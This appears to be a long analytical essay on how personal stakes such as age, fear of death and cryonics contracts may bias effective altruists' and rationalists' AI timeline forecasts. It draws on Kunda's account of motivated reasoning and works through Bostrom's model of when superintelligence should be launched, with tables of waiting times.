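# Motivated cognition about AI timelines: how personal stakes can bias effective altruists and rationalists

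## Personal stakes and motivated cognition in AI forecasting

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability, ideally expressed as a probability for each year rather than a single date. Forecasters most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, so people who predict different dates sometimes disagree only about what the term means. Some forecasters ask instead about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

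Many people who forecast AI timelines have a personal stake in them, meaning that they stand to gain or lose something depending on when AI arrives or what others believe about it. Motivated cognition is reasoning in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects what evidence people look for or how much proof they require. The familiar form is wishful thinking, in which an outcome seems more likely because people want it, but motivated cognition can also make a dreaded outcome seem more likely. Someone who has spent ten years warning about a disaster, for example, may have reasons to keep believing it is likely.

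The question comes up most often about two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on errors of reasoning. Both talk about AI a great deal. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, about level with global health and poverty, and the most engaged respondents rated AI higher than the less engaged did.

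For effective altruists and rationalists, the date they expect advanced AI to arrive can affect whether they start a six-year degree, where they donate and whether they save for a pension. Some hope that advanced AI will cure ageing in time for them or their parents, and others expect it to kill them. A few have a contract for cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain after legal death in the hope of revival in the far future. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. The foundation names Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, two of the community's founders, as public advocates of cryonics.

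### What a stake could distort

Suppose a 70-year-old woman believes that AGI would probably bring treatments for ageing, and expects it in 2045. She puts the chance that it kills or permanently disempowers humanity, often written P(doom), at 10%. She would like it to arrive in 2032. She also thinks that what matters morally is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway (a person-affecting view). Her age could have influenced any of these beliefs and preferences, and that influence would be a different kind of mistake in each case, or no mistake.

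A forecaster's expected date for advanced AI and her probability of catastrophe are both beliefs about the world. If her wish to live has moved the date from 2055 to 2045, or the probability from 30% to 10%, she has made an error, even if she never finds out. The date can eventually be checked, but the probability is harder to check and leaves more room for judgment. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) contrasts two careful writers on AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all happen for a disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well, found each of them unlikely, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Herd thinks both are honest and that framing explains much of the gap between their estimates. If the choice of framing can move an estimate that far, a wish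 that influenced the choice could move it too, without any visible false statement.

Wanting AGI in 2032 because she would like to be alive in 2060 is self-interested, and others may object to her acting on it at their risk, but it is a preference rather than a belief, so she has made no factual error. Herd gives an example in the comments on his post. If the probability of catastrophe were 1%, he writes, he would "roll the dice", partly so that he and the people he loves could enjoy the future instead of dying to avoid that 1%. He doesn't think it is 1%, and given how widely experts disagree, he favours slowing down. He states his preference openly and keeps it separate from his estimate.

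A personal stake doesn't necessarily make people optimistic. The LessWrong post *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with…* compares answers from the site's 2023 survey. People who had signed up for cryonics gave a median 17.5% chance that it would work, assuming no global catastrophe came first, while people who meant to sign up but kept putting it off gave 30%. The people with the most invested were not the most optimistic, though the comparison doesn't show what they would have estimated if they hadn't signed up.

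The remaining premise, the moral one, is awkward because no future event can test it. A person-affecting view tends to give the lives of people now alive heavy weight in the choice of a date. An impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, tends to favour patience if patience lowers the risk of extinction. Someone could adopt the first view because it justifies the hurry they already wanted, or adopt the second because their friends and employer all hold it, which is no better a reason. Ballan reports that endorsing longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, is associated with prioritising AI risks, but the survey can't show which came first. We can only examine how someone came to hold the premise and whether they would keep it if it supported the opposite conclusion.

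### How a wish reaches a conclusion

People can't simply decide to believe what suits them, but they often end up believing it anyway. Psychologists still start from the explanation in Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which separates the goal of being accurate from directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion. A person with a directional goal still tries to be rational. She tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if she can't, she gives the conclusion up. The bias comes from how she searches her memory. She looks for facts and rules that support the conclusion and stops before finding the ones that don't, without noticing that she would have found a different set if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

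People's hopes about AGI could affect which evidence they remember, even if everything they remember is accurate. Someone hoping for AGI soon might remember the tests that AI systems passed years earlier than predicted, while someone hoping for a long wait might remember the missed deadlines for driverless cars.

Holding unwelcome claims to a higher standard of proof has a similar effect. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild, so a general fondness for coffee doesn't explain the result.

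Wishes can bias people's beliefs only as far as they can make a plausible case for them. Klein and Kunda showed people a trivia player with a perfect score and told them that he would be either their partner or their opponent. Those who expected to play against him rated him lower and thought luck mattered more in the game. But even they rated him above average, since they had seen him get everything right. On this account, personal stakes should bias AI timelines most where the evidence is loose enough to support several dates, and hardly at all where it isn't.

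Kunda was more confident that wishes affect conclusions than that she had found the mechanism, and called the case for her proposed mechanism "by no means ironclad". She also raised the possibility that wishes affect only which question people ask. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, so a person who asks "could AGI arrive by 2030?" will collect reasons why it could, and a person who asks "could it take until 2070?" will collect reasons for that, even if their wishes have no further influence. Caring a lot about the answer may not protect against bias. Kunda suspected that when people want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion, they may put the extra effort into justifying that conclusion better, though no one had properly tested this at the time. Her theory is verbal, like most in this field. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) has since offered a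 computational model of the same phenomenon.

Such errors seem hard to catch in AI forecasting. Herd, who worked on a US intelligence research programme about cognitive bias before moving to AI alignment, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular and the expert has had plenty of practice with fast, clear feedback. Broad questions about AI offer little or no feedback. Herd also argues that small biases compound, because the evidence people select affects what they evaluate and later remember, though he admits that no study has measured the total effect. He does not claim to know its direction, as hope for a bright future biases people one way, while attachment to a theory, or pride in being "willing to look doom in the face", may bias them the other way.

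### The bottom line and the decision to stop

Rationalists described a version of this problem long before timelines became a daily topic. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are evidence about which box holds it. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. Even if all the signs are genuine, a reader can learn only who paid more from the conclusion, because the arguer would have written it whatever the signs were. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs of both boxes first and then writes "85%" at the bottom, so the number depends on the signs.

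If a forecaster settles on "AGI within ten years" because she can't bear the alternative, and then reads up on computing trends, she is in the same position as Yudkowsky's clever arguer, except that she is also her own audience. Yudkowsky gives the example of a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for repairs, and looks for reasons why the car might be fine. Whether the driver survives depends on the rule that picked the conclusion, which in this case is never to repair anything expensive.

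A forecaster's personal stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false. *Against the Bottom Line* (2012), a reply on LessWrong, emphasizes the quality of the process that chose the conclusion, and a poor process will sometimes reach a true one. Yudkowsky warned readers of *The Bottom Line* against using it to dismiss arguments they dislike, since "my opponent is a clever arguer" is a clever argument too. In the comment thread, one reader objected that it does matter whether the person trying to persuade you is arguing cleverly or inquiring. Both points seem right, because a speaker's stake is a reason to give less weight to their unsupported claims but not to ignore the arguments they have laid out.

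A month later Yudkowsky extended the point from arguing to searching. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* starts from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one. Yudkowsky saw the same asymmetry in how people decide when to stop looking. They stop when they like the current answer and call for more research when they don't. His example of calling for more research is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that no one had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky suggests that "maybe" Fisher's consulting work for tobacco firms gave him a hidden motive to find the evidence insufficient, and adds that Fisher smoked.

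The essay gives a rough test for both motivated stopping and motivated continuation. Stopping may be motivated when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion and left evidence unread that was quick and easy to check, as when a forecaster reads one encouraging chart and looks no further. Continuation may be motivated when the evidence leans against the conclusion someone wants and they ask for more of a kind that is hard to get and years off, as when a forecaster won't revise a late date until somebody has settled what intelligence is.

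### A worked example

The effect of stopping early is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster wants AI to arrive early and reads up to three arguments about when it will. The arguments are independent, carry equal weight, and are each equally likely to favour "early" or "late". She stops reading as soon as more arguments favour "early" than "late".

Half the time, the first argument favours "early" and she stops there. Otherwise, the first argument counts against "early", and she concludes "early" only if both remaining arguments favour it, which adds 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. So she concludes "early" 5 times in 8, compared with 4 times in 8 if she always read all three arguments.

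Her average margin, though, is still zero. Every early verdict comes with a lead of exactly one argument. Her late verdicts have a lead of one argument (2 times in 8) or of three (1 time in 8), and counting leads for early as positive,

5/8 × 1 + 2/8 × (−1) + 1/8 × (−3) = 0.

She wins more often by winning small and losing big, like a gambler who goes home whenever he is ahead.

Whether this misleads listeners depends on what they hear. A commenter on LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the essay said of statistical tests in general that it matters whether you know the data or know only that the data passed a test the experimenter could stop at will. If each argument has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, a listener who starts at even odds, hears "early" and assumes that the forecaster read all three arguments will move to about 65%. The right figure is 60%, because her "early" verdicts are never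 stronger evidence than a single argument. A listener who knows by how many arguments "early" won will get 60% without knowing anything about her reading habits. The forecaster can mislead herself in the same way if, a year later, she remembers only that she looked into the question and concluded "early".

Reporting the margin helps only if she weighs each argument fairly. If she also holds the "late" arguments to a stricter standard, as Kunda described, the margin is wrong too. The same applies to a forecaster who wants a late date and stops when "late" is ahead.

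### Bias, selection and honest disagreement

If a group with a lot riding on early AI expects early AI, the explanation may be bias, or it may be a selection effect, a skew that comes from who joins the group or speaks up. Imagine a hundred people whose honest estimates of when AGI will arrive run evenly from 2030 to 2079, and only those who expect it before 2050 find the subject urgent enough to join a forum about it. The forum's average will be about 2040, compared with about 2055 for all hundred, even though no member has reasoned badly. Selection can also favor confident people, and Herd worries that the more cautious thinkers are just not speaking up.

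Forecasts may also differ because people have different information, and people with a stake in AI tend to have information that others lack. An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it and may also have used models that outsiders haven't seen. If she gives an earlier date than a professor does, her shares, her experience with the models, or both could explain the difference.

Watching how people respond to new evidence is a limited way to tell whether motives bias their forecasts. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, showed that in a natural model of belief, anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such motive and a different starting belief who ends up with the same beliefs whatever the evidence. Suppose one forecaster starts at even odds on early AI, and her wishes double whatever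 odds the evidence supports. Another has no such wishes and starts at two to one. If both see evidence that triples the odds, both will say six to one, and their answers will keep matching after any further evidence of this kind.

To separate the effect of a motive from that of starting beliefs, a researcher needs to learn something about the beliefs or control the motive. Experiments can control the motive by assigning stakes at random, so that people with different stakes don't also differ in what they knew beforehand. Kunda valued some of the studies she reviewed for this reason. But laboratory stakes are tiny compared with one's own survival, and the questions resolve in minutes.

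The other evidence is closer to actual AI forecasting but less controlled. Formal models of who gains from earlier or later AI can show that a stake exists, along with its direction and size, but not that it has changed anyone's beliefs. Records of old predictions can be used to test the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that favourable predictions about technology tend to fall just within the predictor's lifetime, and can eventually show who was right. Comparisons between groups with different stakes can show that their forecasts differ, but selection or information might also explain the difference. Arguments from careers, money and standing identify pressures worth looking for. First-person reports come closest to the motive, but if Kunda is right about the illusion of objectivity, the people most influenced by their wishes may be the least likely to report it.

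## Models of who gains from earlier or later AI

Before asking whether wishes have biased someone's AI timeline, we need to know which date would be good for them, which isn't obvious. For a woman with cancer, AGI in 2030 might bring a cure, or it might kill her before the cancer does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest attempt to calculate this balance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He had touched on the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made many people take AI risk seriously. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary from an online reading group, lists the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, since people now alive may die this century and advanced technology might save them.

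Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

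(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. It depends much more on how many years AI would add. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

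When a critic said that the model treats a 97% risk as acceptable, Bostrom called that description highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and it compares launching now with never launching, which is easy to improve on. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

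A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, and safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year. If the risk starts at p and falls at rate r, the expected years of life from launching at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p e^(−rt))/m₁.

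The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because many people would die before the risk fell much. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, since little risk is left by then. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk, but at 99% it is best never to launch.

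Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The table shows what they do to the best waiting time in four cases.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
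| Life also twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once | 27.1 years |
| People also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. It shrinks the value of the centuries that a good launch would bring but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon, so people should wait longer. A better life after launch favors launching sooner, and if the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people don't want to put off the good years. Risk aversion means that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom bases the degree of risk aversion on research in health economics, and including it lengthens most of the waits.

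These recommendations would still leave a lot of danger. With all three complications included, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still about 21% at the best launch date, and one that falls by 1% a year is still 48%.

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system, so a pause then is worth more than an earlier one. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default, the risk is 20% or 50%, and people can choose both the speed of development and the length of the pause. They would do best to build AGI immediately and then hold it back for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch it 3.7 years earlier than the default.

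### A simplified version for one person

Bostrom's tables use an average over everyone alive. A smaller model shows how the best date differs from one person to another. Imagine a woman who cares only about living to see a successful launch, after which nothing would kill her. Her yearly risk of dying is m. The probability of catastrophe starts at p and falls continuously at rate r. If the launch comes at time t, her chance of being alive afterwards is

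S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p e^(−rt)).

Write P for the catastrophe risk at a given moment. If she waits a little longer, she may die first and miss a launch that had a 1 − P chance of going well, which costs her m(1 − P) per unit of time. Over the same time the risk falls by rP. She should wait while the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when they are equal:

m(1 − P) = rP, so P = m/(m + r).

The risk reaches that level after (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/m] years. If it starts below that level, she should launch at once. This is Bostrom's formula with the death rate after launch set to zero. For someone with 40 years left, it gives 9.2 years, while his gives 9.4. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a model that counts only living people would produce the same delay again every year, forever. That wouldn't happen here, because the rule sets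 a level of risk rather than a date, and the risk keeps falling.

The next table applies the rule to four people, with risk falling at 10% a year.

| Expected years left | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 3.4 years | 12.5 years | 17.2 years |
| 40 | 20% | None | 9.2 years | 13.9 years |
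| 20 | 33% | None | 4.1 years | 8.8 years |
| 8 | 56% | None | None | 3.6 years |

These people's interests conflict sharply. If the risk starts at 50%, an immediate launch gives each of them a 50% chance of survival. Waiting 12.5 years raises that chance to 70% for the person with an expected 60 years left but cuts it to 18% for the person with an expected eight.

Wishful thinking wouldn't bias everyone's timeline in the same direction. If two people both put the current risk from AI at 50%, the one with eight years left to live should be glad to hear that AGI is coming next year, and the one with 60 should be dismayed. So we can't tell which date a forecaster hopes for just from her fear of dying. We also need to know her age, her health and how dangerous she thinks AI is.

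Bostrom's model and this one both assume a constant death rate, which makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. In a world of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly 0.75% a year, less than a third of the 2.5% he assumes. Death rates climb with age, so most people are less likely to die in the next few years than their life expectancy would suggest. At 0.75% a year, the best wait in the 50% case would be almost 20 years instead of nine. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between the two. Older people would still want an earlier date than younger people.

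The simplified model also leaves out the value of the years spent waiting, the quality of life afterwards, concern for other people, and possible gains in money or reputation. It ignores other ways to live longer, such as slowing ageing through ordinary medicine or using cryonics, and it treats death as the worst outcome. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it objected to that last assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a selfish reason to wait longer than the tables suggest.

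### Who gains most from speed

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier date for AI than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick can't wait for better odds, and people with hard lives have less to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this doesn't make up for their shorter lives. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for the population as a whole moves earlier.

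This depends on old people wanting many more years. Some people feel that a life of about seventy years is complete and that more would add little. On that view, the old would gain much less from AGI, while the young could lose the decades they still expect, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks people feel this way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued the time they had left, but the study didn't measure how much they would value another thousand years.

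Bostrom distinguishes what would benefit people from what they say they want, and a footnote lists reasons the two may differ. An old man may want AI to arrive later for the sake of a grandchild, or may think AI is more dangerous than a younger person does. Some people care about future generations, some want profit or glory, and some misjudge their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. Concern for relatives doesn't clearly favour delay, since the young also have parents and grandparents they want to save.

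People can also have a selfish interest in delay. Bostrom imagines a world in which the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick. They would gain from waiting, and by the time they were old, others with the same reasons to wait would have replaced them.

### One person's interest and humanity's

Bostrom cites Binder's 2021 minimal model of when humanity, rather than any individual, should deploy superintelligence. It has the same form as the simplified model above, except that the danger of waiting is extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, instead of one person's death. In Binder's example, the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year. Under the rule m/(m + r), humanity should then launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about herself would launch at 20%. If the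 AI risk starts at 50%, humanity would wait 39 years and she would wait nine.

Binder noted that most actors probably care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's, and would accept larger risks than humanity should. He concluded that publishing safety research could therefore make extinction more likely. For example, if a newly published technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, a selfish actor who would have waited at 30% now launches, though 15% is still far too high for humanity.

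In 2023 a LessWrong user openly defended the selfish actor's position, proposing that people balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives just in time to save the user and those closest to them. The user saw nothing illogical in this and thought it matched how most people behave, since most people care far more about themselves and their families than about distant generations. Yet the user had never met anyone else who said it, and raising it at meetups had drawn suspicion or hostility, though they weren't sure they had read the reactions correctly. They wondered whether some supporters of faster AI secretly agreed, or agreed without admitting it to themselves, but had some doubt because many of these supporters already post anonymously and so have little reason to hide such a view.

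One respondent accepted the selfish goal but argued that, if AGI is coming soon anyway, people can improve their own odds more by making it safe than by making it faster. Another rejected the goal because every future generation is at stake and most decent people would give their lives to prevent extinction. Someone else doubted that people know what they are offering when they say this, and suggested that death is an abstraction to most of them until they receive a terminal diagnosis. Another argument was that human values will drift over the centuries whatever we do, so a safe launch may not secure the vast future that longtermists hope for, and the people whom delay would kill should therefore count for more.

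### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's paper started a long argument on LessWrong and drew some attention elsewhere, including a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Most critics accepted his arithmetic but objected to what he had left out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper's moral framework guarantees its conclusion. He said that if only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should gamble. He compared this stance to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that the title makes the restriction to existing people clear, that governments spend much more on living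 citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

The results depend heavily on that restriction. A reader who recoded the model tested what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

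The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that years of life don't measure, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for parents offsets concern for children, that AI might explain the world better than anyone does now, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never do. The last answer is the weakest, because a living person's wish for humanity to survive is among her present interests, and leaving it out biases the calculation towards earlier AI. Another commenter pointed out that societies put almost no effort into extending life by centuries, so few people may want the benefit that dominates the model.

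The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says much the same about preferences, and expects that most people would answer with an expletive if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand years of life. His other main objection is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on this shockingly elitist. Bostrom did touch on consent when Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say. He replied that a patient makes the final decision and can still use an analysis of the risks. Consent bears on who may choose the date, but it doesn't change which date would benefit a given person.

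Häggström and Kulveit both fear that people will quote the paper as a case for acceleration and forget its restrictions. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that this was plausible. He had written that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Häggström raises the possibility of motivated reasoning in a reader of the paper, rather than in its author. He describes that reader, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as highly motivated to press ahead, probably more by glory and ambition than by money. He worries that the paper will reinforce this motivation, though he thinks Amodei is clever enough to see the paper's flaws. He infers the motivation from an essay by Amodei and presents no evidence that the paper influenced him. Häggström is 58. Under the simplified model, a person that age has a fairly strong interest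 in faster AI, but he finds acceleration abhorrent.

A commenter sympathetic to Bostrom thought the hostility arose instead because the paper broke a major taboo on LessWrong by pointing out that a pause could deprive billions of living people of medicine that would have saved them. Others answered that LessWrong readers think constantly about their own deaths and their families', and that many live with dread. The 2023 user's experience at meetups fits the idea of a taboo better than the long public argument under Bostrom's post does, since several people there defended his premise. These are a few people's impressions, but if a taboo does exist, more members of the community will want early AGI than will admit it.

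### How a stake could act through a moral view

The woman described earlier, who has 40 years left and puts the risk at 50%, falling by 10% a year, should want to wait about nine years if she counts only herself. If she cares only about humanity's survival, she should want to wait 39 years on Binder's figures. Changing her moral view moves her preferred date by about 30 years, even if her beliefs about AI stay the same.

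She could get the same result while keeping the impersonal view, but only by lowering her estimate of the risk from 50% to about 2.5%. Her friends would ask what evidence had changed her mind. They would find it harder to challenge a change in her view of whether possible future people matter, so on Kunda's account, a wish should most easily influence that view. Adopting the view also has few consequences, because almost no one can affect the launch date by changing their moral view.

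The same could happen to someone who would gain from delay. A healthy person with 60 years left would want to wait 12.5 years for purely selfish reasons, so she would sacrifice less than a dying man by taking an impersonal view.

Bostrom's model can't show that any of this has happened, because it assumes a moral view. People with different values could also want the same date. A selfish woman with 40 years left to live would choose to wait about nine years. An altruist who cares equally about everyone now alive would do the same, since 40 years is Bostrom's average for the whole population. So would a longtermist who cares only about humanity's survival and thinks the risk is 2.5%.

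We would learn more by seeing how someone's preference changes when their personal stake does. If the selfish woman learns that she has eight years left instead of 40, her preferred wait should drop from nine years to zero, while the altruist's should hardly change after the same news. Even this test is imperfect, because the altruist might learn from a diagnosis how bad it is to die, which would give her a legitimate reason to want AGI sooner for everyone.

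## How cryonics membership changes the incentive to hurry

A terminal diagnosis gives a self-interested person a reason to want AGI sooner. A cryonics contract should reduce the incentive to hurry, because someone who might be revived after a successful AGI launch has less to lose by dying before it.

### An argument that ran backwards

At least one LessWrong reader drew the reverse conclusion, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *That Magical Click* (2010), an essay about why a few people accept cryonics as soon as they hear of it. Someone asked whether it would be saner to donate to organisations that fight existential risks than to pay for cryonics. Another reader answered that cryonics at least makes people care about the future, which gives them a reason to donate. A third objected that it also gives members a reason to hurry the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves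 itself far beyond human level, so that it comes before they die. This commenter wanted to slow dangerous AGI research and so thought promoting cryonics was harmful.

Others replied that the argument supports the opposite conclusion, because people in storage can wait as long as researchers need, while people who expect to age and die have a reason to rush. One respondent found the reasoning so strange that they called it motivated cognition. The commenter asked what their motive was supposed to be, but conceded that the claim made no sense and said they had gone back to delete it within minutes.

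A strange argument is poor evidence of a motive, since people also make mistakes about things they have no stake in. It is more suggestive that the commenter then asked for a few minutes to reconstruct the thinking behind their conclusion, and defended the same conclusion on other grounds. Yudkowsky's clever arguer would do this, but so would someone who had good reasons and had briefly forgotten them.

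One of the new grounds was that people who hope to live for a very long time won't consider plans in which superintelligence arrives after their death. This doesn't apply to members who trust their contract, but it may apply to people who hear the sales pitch and never sign, and there are probably many of them. In the same thread, a former employee of Alcor, a cryonics provider, described four years of signing people up. Even those who accepted the idea tended to stall partway through the arrangements, because the process felt at first like retreating from death and then like approaching it. People who stall hope for a long life but lack the contract that would let them wait for it.

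The commenter mainly argued that promoting cryonics draws self-interested people into work on advanced AI, because persuading people to sign up requires explaining the singularity and appealing to their wish to survive. The commenter thought governments and tycoons could more easily control such people through threats, and preferred writing about AI that would bore anyone who cared only about their own survival. They offered their own history as evidence. As a teenager they had hoped to live for millions of years, and they didn't think that teenager should have worked on the singularity. By about 40 they had lost that wish, and they read Yudkowsky to find out whether their research on programming languages might help AGI researchers do something dangerous.

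### The waiting time with a chance of revival

Whether membership makes much difference to a person's preferred date depends on how likely revival is. The simplified waiting-time model needs one more number, c, the chance that a woman who has died will live again if AI goes well. Her chance of benefiting from a launch at time t becomes

S(t) = [c + (1 − c)e^(−mt)] × (1 − p e^(−rt)).

The first bracket is the chance that she is either still alive at the launch or dead but revivable. The second is the chance that the launch goes well. She should still launch when the risk has fallen to a set level, but her death rate m gives way to a smaller number k:

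P = k/(k + r), where k = m(1 − c)e^(−mt) / [c + (1 − c)e^(−mt)].

Here k is the rate at which her chance of being alive or revivable falls as she waits. It starts at m(1 − c) and shrinks over time, so there is no simple formula for the date, but it can be found numerically. The table gives results for someone with 40 years left and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Chance of revival if AI goes well | Best wait | Risk at launch | Her chance of living afterwards |
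|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 9.7 years | 19% | 64% |
| 17.5% | 11.2 years | 16% | 67% |
| 25% | 12.3 years | 15% | 68% |
| 50% | 17.2 years | 9% | 75% |
| 90% | 39.2 years | 1% | 93% |

The replies in 2010 were right that membership reduces the incentive to hurry, but the effect is small unless revival is likely. At a 17.5% chance of revival, the median answer from members in LessWrong's 2023 survey, membership should make a selfish person willing to wait only about two more years. At 90%, her k falls to about 0.1% a year, the same as the extinction risk in Binder's example. She would then wait 39 years, as long as humanity should on his figures, and would have the same reason to be patient as someone who cares only about the survival of the species.

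Older people gain more from membership when others choose the date. If launching at once carried a 50% risk, a woman with eight years left and a 25% chance of revival would wait about five months instead of launching at once. With a 50% chance of revival, she would wait five years. If a younger person made her wait 12.5 years, a 25% chance of revival would raise her chance of living afterwards from 18% to 35%. A 50% chance of revival would raise it to 52%, slightly higher than if the launch had come at once.

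In the model, storage never fails, a catastrophe destroys the people in storage along with everyone else, and only a successful launch can bring anyone back. Dropping the first assumption shortens the long waits most. If a preserved person faces a 1% yearly chance that the provider goes bankrupt or lets her thaw, the best wait falls from 39 years to about 23 in the 90% case, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 in the 25% case.

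In the model, revival is also as good as never having died. But the former Alcor employee met people who found it unthinkable to lose their family, friends and culture, and others who felt guilty at the thought of surviving when their loved ones had not. Someone who thinks revival is worth half as much as staying alive should halve c, and will be less patient.

### Who joins, and what joining does to their beliefs

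A cryonics contract makes a given person more patient about AGI, but the people who buy one may be unusually keen to stay alive. In *That Magical Click*, Yudkowsky recalls a typical story from a gathering of young cryonicists. A woman had seen something about cryonics on television as a small girl, and it had made sense to her because she didn't want to die. Members could therefore still want AGI sooner than the average person does.

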